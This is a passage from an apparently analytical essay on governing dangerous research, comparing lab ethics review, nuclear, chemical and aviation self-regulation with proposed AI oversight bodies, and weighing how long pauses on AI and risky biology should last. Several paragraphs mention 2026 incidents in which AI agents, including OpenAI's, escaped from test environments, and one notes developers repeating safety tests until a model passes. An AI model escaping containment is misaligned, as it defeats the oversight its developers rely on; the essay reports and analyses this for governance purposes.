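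Nishi and colleagues want conferences to close this loophole by requiring authors to disclose earlier flags confidentially, so that an independent ethics reviewer can reassess the concern. Authors who didn't disclose them would be hard to catch unless conferences shared their records. The group also proposes an ethics check early in a project, which authors would have to complete before submitting the full paper.

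### Questions asked in the laboratory

Researchers make many important decisions after they receive a grant and before they write a paper. Erik Fisher of Arizona State University developed a method for examining these decisions as researchers make them, called socio-technical integration research. A social scientist joins a laboratory for several weeks and regularly asks its members about a choice they are making. The questions cover what prompted the choice, what considerations bear on it, what the alternatives are and what each might lead to.

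*STIR* (Fisher and Guston, 2012) describes a project in which ten doctoral students each studied two laboratories, across ten countries. Researchers often began by denying that they made decisions. One laboratory director told a student, "We don't really make decisions around here." Over the following weeks, many came to describe their work differently, and some mentioned ethical or environmental considerations they had previously left out. These are changes in awareness and stated attitude.

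Conduct also changed in a few cases. In an environmental engineering laboratory, the student Bastien Miorin talked with a researcher about how the group disposed of nanomaterials, which are particles so small that they can behave differently from the same substance in bulk. The researcher called the conversation "a waste of time" and dismissed the idea that the public might be concerned. Soon afterwards, the researcher stopped throwing nanomaterials into the municipal waste and called a meeting to ask whether the group should treat them as hazardous. The group could not settle the question, and the researcher decided that such conversations were useful because they could reveal gaps in policy that only people working in the laboratory would come across.

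At another laboratory, questions about safety led several people to start wearing their lab coats again. A year and a half after a study in his laboratory, one director said that only some of the changes had lasted. He thought a change lasted only when it was related to what the student wanted from the research.

The social scientists were reporting changes they had hoped to bring about, in laboratories that had agreed to host them, and the report gives no comparison with laboratories that had no visitor. Most of the changes were also small. Disposing of waste more carefully is worthwhile, but much easier than giving up an experiment. The method does reach the choices inside a project that Heather Douglas considers impossible to oversee from outside, while leaving the decisions to the scientists. Its main practical drawback is the cost of placing a trained social scientist in every laboratory,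 so it might be best to reserve it for the few where a mistake could be catastrophic.

### Codes of conduct and a student competition

A code of conduct costs far less. The best-known recent one in biosecurity is the Tianjin guidelines of 2021. Tianjin University, Johns Hopkins University and the InterAcademy Partnership, a global network of science academies, developed them with scientists from many countries. Their ten principles, which institutions can use to write or improve their own codes, include obeying the law, weighing the possible harms of research, training staff, taking care over what to publish, and cooperating internationally.

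The guidelines bind nobody unless an institution or government adopts them. No study appears to have measured whether scientists in institutions that adopted them know more about misuse, think differently about it or behave differently. The evidence from ethics courses suggests that a code by itself will mostly add knowledge. A code could still give a junior researcher something to point to when she objects to a senior colleague's plan, a benefit that no test of knowledge would detect.

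The International Genetically Engineered Machine (iGEM) competition combines teaching with enforceable rules. Each year hundreds of student teams engineer organisms and present the results. They must describe their safety precautions and get permission before using any organism or genetic part that is not on a list of lower-risk ones. They may not release engineered organisms outside the laboratory, and the organisers can disqualify teams that break the rules. Teams also receive credit for considering how their projects might affect other people.

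The permission rule directly controls what teams do, because a team that wants to compete has to ask before it starts. It also reaches people early in their careers, when they are learning what normal laboratory practice is. But teams may comply only to stay in the competition. Finding out whether the habit of asking lasts would require following former competitors into their later laboratories and comparing them with similar biologists who never took part. No published study seems to have done this.

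## Whether industries can police themselves: nuclear power, chemicals and aviation

Ethics courses and reviews mostly try to change one researcher or one project at a time. Three industries have tried to make whole organisations more careful by having them watch or learn from one another. American nuclear operators inspect each other's plants, chemical companies adopted a shared code of conduct, and pilots report their own mistakes to an agency that cannot punish them.

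### Nuclear power

In March 1979 part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania. Little radiation escaped, but the American industry then stopped expanding for more than thirty years. A presidential commission told the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence" and to obey a stricter regulator. That December the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

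Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) describes an industry in which each utility had behaved like an "island unto itself". After the accident, managers understood that the public and the government would judge every utility by the worst one. A utility with an excellent record could lose its business because of poor training at another company's plant, so it had a selfish reason to care about that plant. The law added a financial reason by requiring every operator to pay an extra premium if any one of them has a major accident, as the commentator Reddy explains in a post on AI insurance.

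The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill studied INPO in 2010 as a possible model for oil drilling. At the time 26 utilities ran 104 reactors at 66 sites, and INPO inspected each site every two years:

1. A team of about 20 people spends two weeks studying data from the site. A third are permanent inspectors, a third are on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest come from other utilities for that inspection only.
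2. The team spends two weeks at the plant, watching how people operate and maintain it and how they perform in a simulator. Writing and reviewing the report takes another week or two.
3. INPO grades the site from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year its president reads every site's grade to the 26 chief executives in a private room. An executive whose site has a 4 must explain why on the spot. A 5 triggers a shutdown, but INPO had given none since the late 1980s.
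4. The operators' mutual insurance company looks at the grades and charges better sites less. A utility that left INPO would probably lose its cover.

INPO does not publish the grades, but it tells the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, about serious problems. From December 1984 its inspectors reported widespread safety failings at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where some employees slept on the job. INPO sent letters and more inspectors for over two years before the NRC ordered the plant to shut down. An industry panel then condemned the owner's plan for restarting it, and several top executives lost their jobs. Other utilities learned that INPO had real power, but the case suggests that peer disapproval was not enough without action by the regulator.

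The industry's safety record has improved greatly. The NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026) lists only two events at commercial reactors between 2007 and 2023 that met its criteria for an "abnormal occurrence". It is hard to tell how much INPO contributed, because every utility joined, leaving no comparison group, and the NRC tightened its own rules after the accident. Safety also partly paid for itself, since an emergency shutdown is expensive. Inspectors have also missed serious problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten almost through the steel lid of the reactor vessel, although both INPO and the NRC had been inspecting the plant for years.

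New reactor companies are now testing the arrangement. Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, reports that only one of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors had joined INPO's scheme for reactor suppliers. An adviser to one of the others said it was too early to commit. Most of these companies have never built a reactor, so they have less to lose from another company's accident than a utility with ten reactors does. The NRC plans fewer inspections, partly because its chairman considers the industry's own safety culture strong. That reasoning is risky if INPO was effective because the NRC backed it.

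### Chemicals

In December 1984 gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent. Polls found that most people did not distinguish between chemical companies, so the companies shared a reputation. In 1989 the industry's American trade association required all its members to adopt Responsible Care, a programme that had begun in Canada.

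Responsible Care had over 100 management practices but set no targets. For example, companies had to make "ongoing" reductions in waste but could choose how large. Each company assessed its own progress and sent the result to the association. A board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members but had never done so.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, followed 3,606 chemical plants from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each plant's toxic emissions by how dangerous the chemicals were, and adjusted for its size and type of product. Members were dirtier than comparable companies to begin with. After the programme started, the yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members but only about 2 points among members. Members also improved more slowly relative to similar plants, though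 this difference was no longer statistically significant once they adjusted for lasting differences between companies. They concluded that some companies had probably joined to improve their reputation and done little to cut their emissions. The industry cut its toxic emissions by nearly half in this period, so a member could truthfully advertise its progress even if it was improving more slowly than non-members.

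Companies that joined Responsible Care may have been the ones that would have struggled to cut pollution anyway. To allow for this, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, looked for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant they were measuring. For example, if local pressure makes Dow clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining costs Dow less. That pressure has no direct effect on Dow's plant in Louisiana, so a change in Louisiana is more likely to be due to membership. Using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, they estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent. That increase is equivalent to nearly four years of reductions at the average plant, where pollution was falling by 4 per cent a year.

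The exact figure is doubtful, partly because the method fails if a company that cleans up one plant uses what it learned at its other plants. An earlier version of the study, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, used fewer plants and found increases of 7 to 9 per cent in only some of its tests. But neither pair of researchers found that members polluted less on average.

The results for accidents were different. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), by the same two economists, estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69 per cent. A second method, which matched members with similar non-members, put the reduction at 0.66 accidents, much smaller but still worthwhile. One likely explanation is that an explosion kills a company's own workers and wrecks its own plant,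 while most of the harm from routine pollution falls on other people. If so, an industry code protects the public best against harms that companies and their workers would also suffer.

From 2005 members had to obtain certification from an outside auditor, which should have fixed the most obvious weakness. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members with non-members at 821 plants before and after the change and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities. Both studies could have missed a small benefit. Still, an audit may achieve little if it mainly checks that a company has the right procedures, and if a company that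 does badly faces few consequences. By contrast, a poor grade from INPO embarrasses a chief executive in front of his peers, raises the insurance bill and may bring in the regulator.

### Aviation

In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a crew from another airline had nearly hit the same mountain. That airline had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach pilots at other airlines. *NASA ASRS Reports*, a guide from the pilots' association AOPA, traces the Aviation Safety Reporting System to the investigation of this crash.

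Since 1976 pilots, air traffic controllers and others have been able to report mistakes and hazards in confidence to NASA, which does not regulate airlines. NASA removes the names, analyses the reports and publishes what it learns. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines, promises not to use the reports to punish anyone, except where they concern accidents or crimes.

If the FAA learns of the mistake in another way, it can still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it waives the penalty if the pilot reported the mistake promptly. According to NASA, the waiver applies only if the violation was inadvertent and the FAA has not found the pilot guilty of another in the previous five years.

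Reports and punishment have to be separate because otherwise pilots would do better to stay silent. Suppose a pilot drifts from the assigned altitude, has a 2 per cent chance of being caught, and would lose his licence for 60 days if he were. If he says nothing, he loses 1.2 days on average. If reporting meant certain punishment, he would lose all 60 by reporting. With the waiver, he loses no days by reporting and removes the small risk he already had. The FAA gives up very few punishments, because it would never have heard of most of these mistakes without the reports.

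Nobody has a good measure of how many lives the system has saved. Major airline accidents fell from 14 or 15 a year in the 1950s to 4 or 5 by 1991, even as the number of flights grew at least tenfold. But the decline began long before 1976, and better aircraft explain much of it. Voluntary reports also cannot show how often a mistake happens, because an unknown number of people make it and don't report it.

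### What would work for laboratories and AI companies

All three industries organised themselves after a disaster that the industry survived. A community whose first disaster could end it, or kill everyone, has to find a reason to organise before that disaster happens.

Biologists share a fate to some extent, mainly through their funders. The accidents in American federal laboratories in 2014 led to a pause in funding for university researchers who had nothing to do with them. But this shared fate depends on people knowing where the harm came from. If nobody can tell whether an outbreak began in a laboratory, careful researchers may decide it is safer to deny the possibility than to confront a careless colleague. King and Lenox saw a similar danger in the chemical industry, where a trade association could protect its members by improving their image instead of their conduct.

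AI companies' interests are less closely tied than the utilities' were. Most utilities in 1979 had a local monopoly and lost nothing by helping a badly run plant in another state. A catastrophe would probably bring tougher rules for all AI companies, but they compete with each other, so one that helps a careless company is helping a rival. Customers have not punished carelessness much either. OpenAI was turning away subscribers less than two months after it disclosed the Hugging Face break-in.

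AI companies could afford inspection on INPO's scale, but it would be far too expensive for most university laboratories. INPO's 2010 budget of $99 million came to $1.5 million per site, more than many laboratories' entire budgets. Such inspection might still suit the few dozen laboratories worldwide that handle the deadliest pathogens. Inspectors also need to know what good work looks like. American reactors use a small number of designs, and INPO can compare each plant with decades of records from the others. Nobody has such records for a new kind of AI model or an altered virus, so even evaluators with full access to an AI company would have to work out some standards as they went along.

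The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) can turn to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses power stations and can close them, when a member ignores it. An AI version of INPO would have no such regulator behind it, because nobody in the United States needs a comparable licence to train an AI model. Insurance is a weak substitute for now, because insurers usually set premiums from past claims, and there are few claims to use when the harms have not happened yet. University biologists are better placed to police themselves, since their funders can already stop a project.

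Safe reporting seems the easiest of these practices to copy. Spills, needle injuries and equipment failures are common in laboratories, and one laboratory can learn from another's mistakes. A researcher whose experiment produces something unexpectedly dangerous would be harder to protect. Under the 2026 American policy she would have to halt the work, and no waiver could spare her that, because halting is the purpose of the rule. A funder could still promise to keep paying her staff during the review and not to count the report against her next application.

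Incident reports are most useful when disasters resemble small failures. A thousand reports of spills would not have helped anyone predict the mousepox result. AI companies can now learn a lot about containing agents from a series of incidents in which models escaped from test environments. They can learn little from these incidents about whether a model could help someone start an epidemic, and they cannot wait for small epidemics to find out.

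### Proposals to copy these bodies

Most recent proposals for self-regulation concern AI. In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) draw on aviation and nuclear power to argue that voluntary bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, can do important safety work. They are probably right that such bodies can help members share expertise. But the Forum has no regulator behind it that could shut a member down, so it looks more like early Responsible Care than INPO.

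A proposal in Lawfare would supply the missing authority. The companies would write binding rules for themselves, and the government could approve or change them, as it does for the body that oversees American stockbrokers. Every major developer except xAI already belongs to the Forum, so the new body could build on it. But the government would have to understand the rules well enough to reject bad ones. In 2004 American financial regulators let the largest investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme, and four years later the regulators' chairman called it "fundamentally flawed". Binding rules would be better than a voluntary programme, but officials would still know much less about AI than the companies they supervised.

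Other proposals copy aviation. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database* (2025) suggests a confidential reporting hub at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), because companies already work with NIST and it does not regulate them. The Federation of American Scientists has published a similar plan for a voluntary hub. But the aviation system relies on both NASA's neutrality and the FAA's promise not to punish, and NIST cannot make that promise on behalf of the courts, the states or other federal agencies. A company whose lawyers expect a lawsuit will probably report little.

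*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would make incident reporting a legal duty, on the grounds that advanced AI, like nuclear power, aviation and dual-use biology, could threaten national security. The duty would cover incidents that happen after a company has deployed a model. It could therefore have missed the most alarming incident of 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped during a test. A supporter of a federal database quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* would require companies to report deaths and other grave events, but would keep the reporting of near misses voluntary. Aviation has a similar system, but an AI company would often have to decide for itself whether an escape that did little damage was grave.

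In 2026, after the test escapes, a proposal called SAFE set out an exchange where organisations would share incidents involving AI agents. According to Cybersecurity Dive, members would have four business days to report an incident to the exchange and 30 days to publish a preliminary account, subject to security and legal limits. In CircleID's article *Safe for Whom?*, a pilot worries that companies could use such limits to hide information that is merely embarrassing. Aviation keeps individual reports confidential, but any pilot can read the lessons from them, including one who flies alone and doesn't work for an airline.

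## What a delay is worth and how readiness could be recognised

Setting up inspectors, a regulator and a safe way to report mistakes takes years. Whether dangerous research should wait for them depends on how much safer each year of delay would make it and on what would be lost by waiting. People who want to wait "until we are ready" rarely estimate either, so it is hard to tell how long they would wait or what would persuade them to stop.

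### A worked example

In an invented case, going ahead now carries a 10 per cent chance of losing everything at stake. Each year of delay that people use well cuts the remaining risk by a fifth. Each year of delay also loses 1 per cent of the value at stake, because people go without the benefits.

| Year of delay | Risk at the start | Risk at the end | Gain (points) | Cost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
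| First | 10% | 8% | 2.00 | 1 |
| Second | 8% | 6.4% | 1.60 | 1 |
| Third | 6.4% | 5.12% | 1.28 | 1 |
| Fourth | 5.12% | 4.10% | 1.02 | 1 |
| Fifth | 4.10% | 3.28% | 0.82 | 1 |

A fourth year of delay is just worthwhile and a fifth is not, so the best delay is four years. Waiting another year is worthwhile as long as the remaining risk, multiplied by the share of it that a year removes, is greater than the loss from a year's delay. With these figures, that is true while the remaining risk is above 5 per cent.

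The answer is very sensitive to how much people achieve in a year. If they cut the risk by a tenth each year instead of a fifth, the first year of delay breaks even and each later year is a net loss. If nobody uses the time, the risk stays at 10 per cent and no delay is worthwhile. The case for waiting therefore depends heavily on its third premise, that people can become more responsible if they have time.

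Nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the danger from AI. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) modelled a regulator that, without knowing this, must promise to keep the risk of catastrophe below about 5 per cent a month and to delay development by no more than a year, so that a rival cannot catch up. Without safety research, the most advanced model in the scenario would be about 57 times too dangerous, so researchers would have to halve the danger almost six times. This would take at least 17 months if they devoted all their computing power to safety, and they would have 30 months (18 for development at full speed and 12 of delay). If their research were half as productive, it would take 34 months, and no rule could keep both promises.

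Gan took the main inputs from the AI Futures Project's guesses, including a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe at full speed, so these months are not a forecast. They still illustrate a real difficulty, because a government that promises both a short delay and a low risk is assuming a rate of progress it does not know.

Rivals who continue the research also reduce the value of a delay. Suppose that in the worked example each year of waiting brings a 5 per cent chance that a careless rival finishes first, and that this would carry a 30 per cent risk of catastrophe. The overall risk after one year is then 9.1 per cent instead of 8. The delay lowers the risk by only 0.9 percentage points, so even the first year is no longer worthwhile. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, assumes that a country leading in AI by six months could pause alone for about a year before a follower caught up. Catching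 up would take longer than six months because the follower learns much of what it knows from the leader and has less to copy as the gap closes.

### Bostrom's calculation

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) asked how long people should wait before launching AI that far surpasses them. He compared the launch to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, and counted only the years of life that people alive today can expect.

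Bostrom assumes that without superintelligence the average person has 40 years left. He also assumes that a successful launch would bring new medicine that gives everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, and so a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, launching gives a longer expected life unless the chance that it kills everyone is above about 97 per cent, because a 3 per cent chance of 1,400 years gives an expected 42 years. If success added only 20 years to each life, the threshold would be 33 per cent.

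When waiting is possible, Bostrom weighs the falling risk of the launch against the 2.5 per cent of people who die each year in his model. If the risk falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is about eight months for a starting risk of 20 per cent and 9.4 years for a starting risk of 50 per cent. In the worked example, where the risk starts at 10 per cent and falls by a fifth each year, his formula gives a wait of about five weeks, because waiting a full year would lower the risk by 2 percentage points while about 2.5 per cent of people died.

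Some of his results change completely when the assumptions change slightly. If the launch carries a 50 per cent risk that safety work cannot reduce, the best choice in the basic model is to launch at once. If people also value each future year 3 per cent less than the one before, the best choice in the tables of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* is never to launch.

In *Full speed ahead!*, Olle Häggström, a mathematician who writes about AI risk, rejects this way of counting value because it leaves out future generations and what living people want for them. He thinks most people would consider it mad to accept even a 1 per cent chance of an AI apocalypse in return for a life of 1,000 years. He also says that nobody should launch superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and points out that Bostrom does not mention consent.

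In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom said that he was setting future generations aside. Discussing the paper on LessWrong, he added that he would not defend this as the right view all things considered, only as one part of a more complex one. He also argued that governments in practice care much more about their present citizens than about people who may live thousands of years from now.

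The answer depends largely on which people are counted. Someone who believes that most of what is at stake lies in the far future might estimate that a year's delay loses 0.1 per cent of it instead of 1 per cent. In the worked example, that person should wait 14 years instead of four. In 2003 Bostrom himself calculated that a utilitarian who counts everyone who might ever live should accept a delay of more than 10 million years to reduce the risk of extinction by one percentage point.

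A better formula would not meet Häggström's demand for consent, because being right about the odds does not entitle anyone to gamble with other people's lives. Consent matters especially if developers choose the date themselves. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) concluded that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even bigger risks than would be rational for humanity as a whole. But waiting also affects people who never agreed to it, including those who die of a disease that the technology would have cured.

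### When to pause

People who agree on how long to wait may still disagree on when to start. David Collingridge described this difficulty, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can easily change it but cannot foresee its effects. Once the effects are plain, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. One of Collingridge's examples was an early British royal commission on the car, which thought the most serious problem was dust from untarred roads. If the country had paused motoring to study its dangers, researchers would probably have studied dust and missed the more serious problems.

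The Collingridge dilemma gives some support to a late pause. Bostrom recommends developing AI quickly and then pausing just before full deployment, when researchers can study the finished system. In one of his scenarios, safety work during the pause reduces the risk at a rate of 70 per cent a year for about four months, then 25 per cent a year for another year, and 5 per cent a year after that. If the risk starts at 20 or 50 per cent, the best pause lasts 1.3 years, which is when the rate drops to 5 per cent. Bostrom also warns that if people pause too early and learn little, they may refuse to pause again when it would help.

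A late pause works only if it is well timed and the developer is still willing to stop once the product is finished. In Gan's scenario, three quarters of the danger comes in the last three months of an 18-month development, so a regulator who acted three months late would be too late to prevent most of it. By then somebody could also steal the system. With mirror bacteria, a late pause would be worse than useless, because the finished organism is itself the danger.

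Collingridge's answer was to favour technologies that people can easily correct and to avoid depending on any one of them too early. That is good advice about cars, but it doesn't help if the first serious mistake can't be undone. In that kind of research, scientists need to stop before the dangerous thing exists and learn what they can from its harmless parts, as the biologists who studied mirror life did.

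### A date or a demonstration

Somebody also has to decide when the pause is over. *The scramble getting in position to pace the frontier* raises this problem for a deal on AI, asking whether anyone could describe the deal's second phase well enough to know when they had reached it.

The simplest solution is to fix a date. *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, recommends delaying superintelligence until 2040, ten years later than it would otherwise arrive in the scenario. The United States and China make an agreement in 2029, pause in 2035 when AI has reached the level of the best human experts, and resume five years later. In the meantime, inspectors count chips and audit data centres.

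If a pause ends on a fixed date, nobody has to certify that it is over, and people may accept the sacrifice more readily because they know when it will end. But the pause would end even if nobody had used the time. A company or country could also spend it stockpiling chips so that it could race ahead as soon as the pause ended.

The agreement may not last until the date, either. Computing power keeps growing during a pause, so a country that cheats can catch up faster. In Gan's example, the follower would need 12 months to catch the leader if it cheated at the start of the pause, but less than six if it cheated after two years. Both countries therefore need more monitoring to deter each other, and after about 19 months the monitoring costs them more than the agreement is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring would make the agreement last nearly 32 months, far short of Plan A's five years.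 These figures again rest on assumed costs and benefits, but they suggest a long pause needs steadily better inspection.

Under a safety demonstration, the pause ends instead when the developer shows that the risk is below an agreed limit. The AI Futures Project suggests allowing each company less than a 1 per cent existential risk per month, as judged by independent assessors, though it admits that this may be difficult to do competently. This limit is much looser than it sounds, because a company that stayed at 1 per cent for a year would run a risk of about 11 per cent, and three such companies would together run a risk of about 30 per cent if their risks were independent.

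AI companies currently set most of their own thresholds. The 166 experts who took part in the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set them alone. Independent assessors would help, but a company that chose and paid them could look for lenient ones. It could also repeat a test until its model passed.

Even honest tests may provide little information about moderate risks. In Bostrom's model, a system with a 20 per cent chance of causing catastrophe fails a fifth of its tests, so it has about a 51 per cent chance of passing three in a row. A system with half that risk has about a 73 per cent chance. Three passes therefore hardly distinguish the two, although repeated failures would reveal a very dangerous system.

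Tests can still make a pause more useful, because the pause can end early if the results are good. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, acting on test results shortens the average wait from 6.3 years to 4.2, with a slightly higher risk at launch. In another, acting on them lengthens the wait from 1.3 years to 3.2 and lowers the risk from about 20 per cent to 17.

Whether developers could ever meet the standard depends on what they can test safely. A drug company can start with a few volunteers and stop if they fall ill. Nobody can fully test mirror bacteria without making them, so the halt on creating them may last indefinitely. That is acceptable because little would be lost if it never ended.

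### Scientific consensus and public support

The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until the public strongly supports development and scientists broadly agree that it will proceed "safely and controllably". The signatories include the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry, and the political strategist Steve Bannon.

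The signatories disagree about what the statement calls for. The computer scientist Stuart Russell says it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, in an article republished by Asia Times, describes it as an unequivocal call for a global ban. Both descriptions are possible because how long the prohibition lasts depends on how strictly people interpret its two conditions, and the statement does not name anyone to interpret them. The 2015 statement on embryo editing did not name anyone to interpret its conditions either.

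Whoever chose the experts could largely decide whether there was a scientific consensus. AI companies employ many of the leading specialists, so a majority might favour going ahead, while a rule that required near unanimity would let a few people block it for ever. Scientists can reach a consensus, as they did in the 1970s about the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli*. But they had experimental results to draw on, whereas researchers barred from building superintelligence would have to rely on evidence from weaker systems.

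Public support is also easy to misrepresent. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) describes an American poll that the institute released with the statement. In it, 64 per cent said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, and only 5 per cent supported current unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded that 95 per cent of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". The 5 per cent figure does not establish that, because someone can want regulation, or be undecided, without opposing a race. A company could just as easily ask people whether they want AI to cure cancer and report their answers as support for superintelligence.

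A citizens' panel that hears evidence from both sides, like the one in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in 1976, would be harder to mislead. But the people of Cambridge decided about laboratories in their own city. No existing panel or parliament can consent on behalf of the whole world, and a vote in the United States would not meet Häggström's condition.

### Security first, then reflection

The philosopher Toby Ord set a far more demanding standard in *The Precipice* (2020). He wants humanity first to reach "existential security", in which the risk of losing its whole future is low and stays low. He then proposes a Long Reflection, perhaps lasting centuries, when people would work out what kind of future they want before making any major irreversible change.

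Ord sensibly puts survival before reflection, since people can't reflect unless they survive. His order also gives them something definite to do with the time, unlike the Bishop of Ripon's ten-year holiday. Most research could continue, and some would be essential, since protection against pandemics requires new vaccines and better detection.

The security would have to be very good, because a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent adds up to a 39 per cent chance of catastrophe over 500 years. Inspectors could check parts of the work, such as whether laboratories are secure, but no institution could certify that the total risk was low enough and would remain so. Bostrom argues that superintelligence might help to reduce the other risks, in which case people could be waiting for a level of security that they cannot reach without it.

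It is even less clear who could declare the reflection finished. Philosophers have disagreed for more than two thousand years about what makes a good life. A world authority with the final word could end the discussion once people reached the conclusion it preferred, or prolong it to stay in power. Ord's proposal therefore does little to help decide when to lift a moratorium on a particular experiment. It makes more sense as a warning about the few decisions that would bind every later generation, which may include building superintelligence.

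### Whether the pause would ever end

A temporary halt may become permanent if nobody can say when the conditions for ending it are met. Bostrom counts this among the ways a pause could do harm and suggests two reasons it might happen. People often put off something frightening when the moment comes, and they may do so again each time a new date arrives. The people in charge are also usually neither very old nor very ill, so they can wait, and by the time they no longer can, others with the same attitude may have replaced them.

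Temporary halts have become permanent before. In March 2011, after the Fukushima accident, Germany shut its oldest nuclear reactors for what was supposed to be three months. They never reopened, and the country closed its last reactors in 2023.

The pauses on recombinant DNA, bird flu experiments and federal gain-of-function funding all ended, the longest after little more than three years, and in each case some scientists badly wanted to go back to work. AI companies would want this at least as much, and Bostrom himself thinks competition would probably prevent endless postponement. A leading developer's voluntary pause is especially unlikely to become permanent, because the developer has a strong reason to end it when a rival catches up.

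The danger is greater when one body controls the technology everywhere. A strict global ban would be the hardest kind for a careless rival to evade, but it would also leave nobody free to show that the fears were exaggerated. As chips became cheaper and methods improved, authorities would probably need more and more surveillance to enforce the ban.

Supporters of a pause can reply that society is able to lift a ban that has lasted too long but not to undo a catastrophe. That is a good reason to risk waiting somewhat too long, although it does not help anyone who dies during the wait. The argument is stronger for stopping mirror bacteria, which hardly anyone needs, than for stopping a technology that might cure many diseases.

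A law can reduce the danger by expiring on a set date unless legislators renew it, but they may renew it without reconsidering it. The American clause that blocks trials of embryo editing lapses with each spending law, and Congress has kept renewing it. Renewal would be less automatic if legislators had to say each time what evidence they were still waiting for and who was collecting it.
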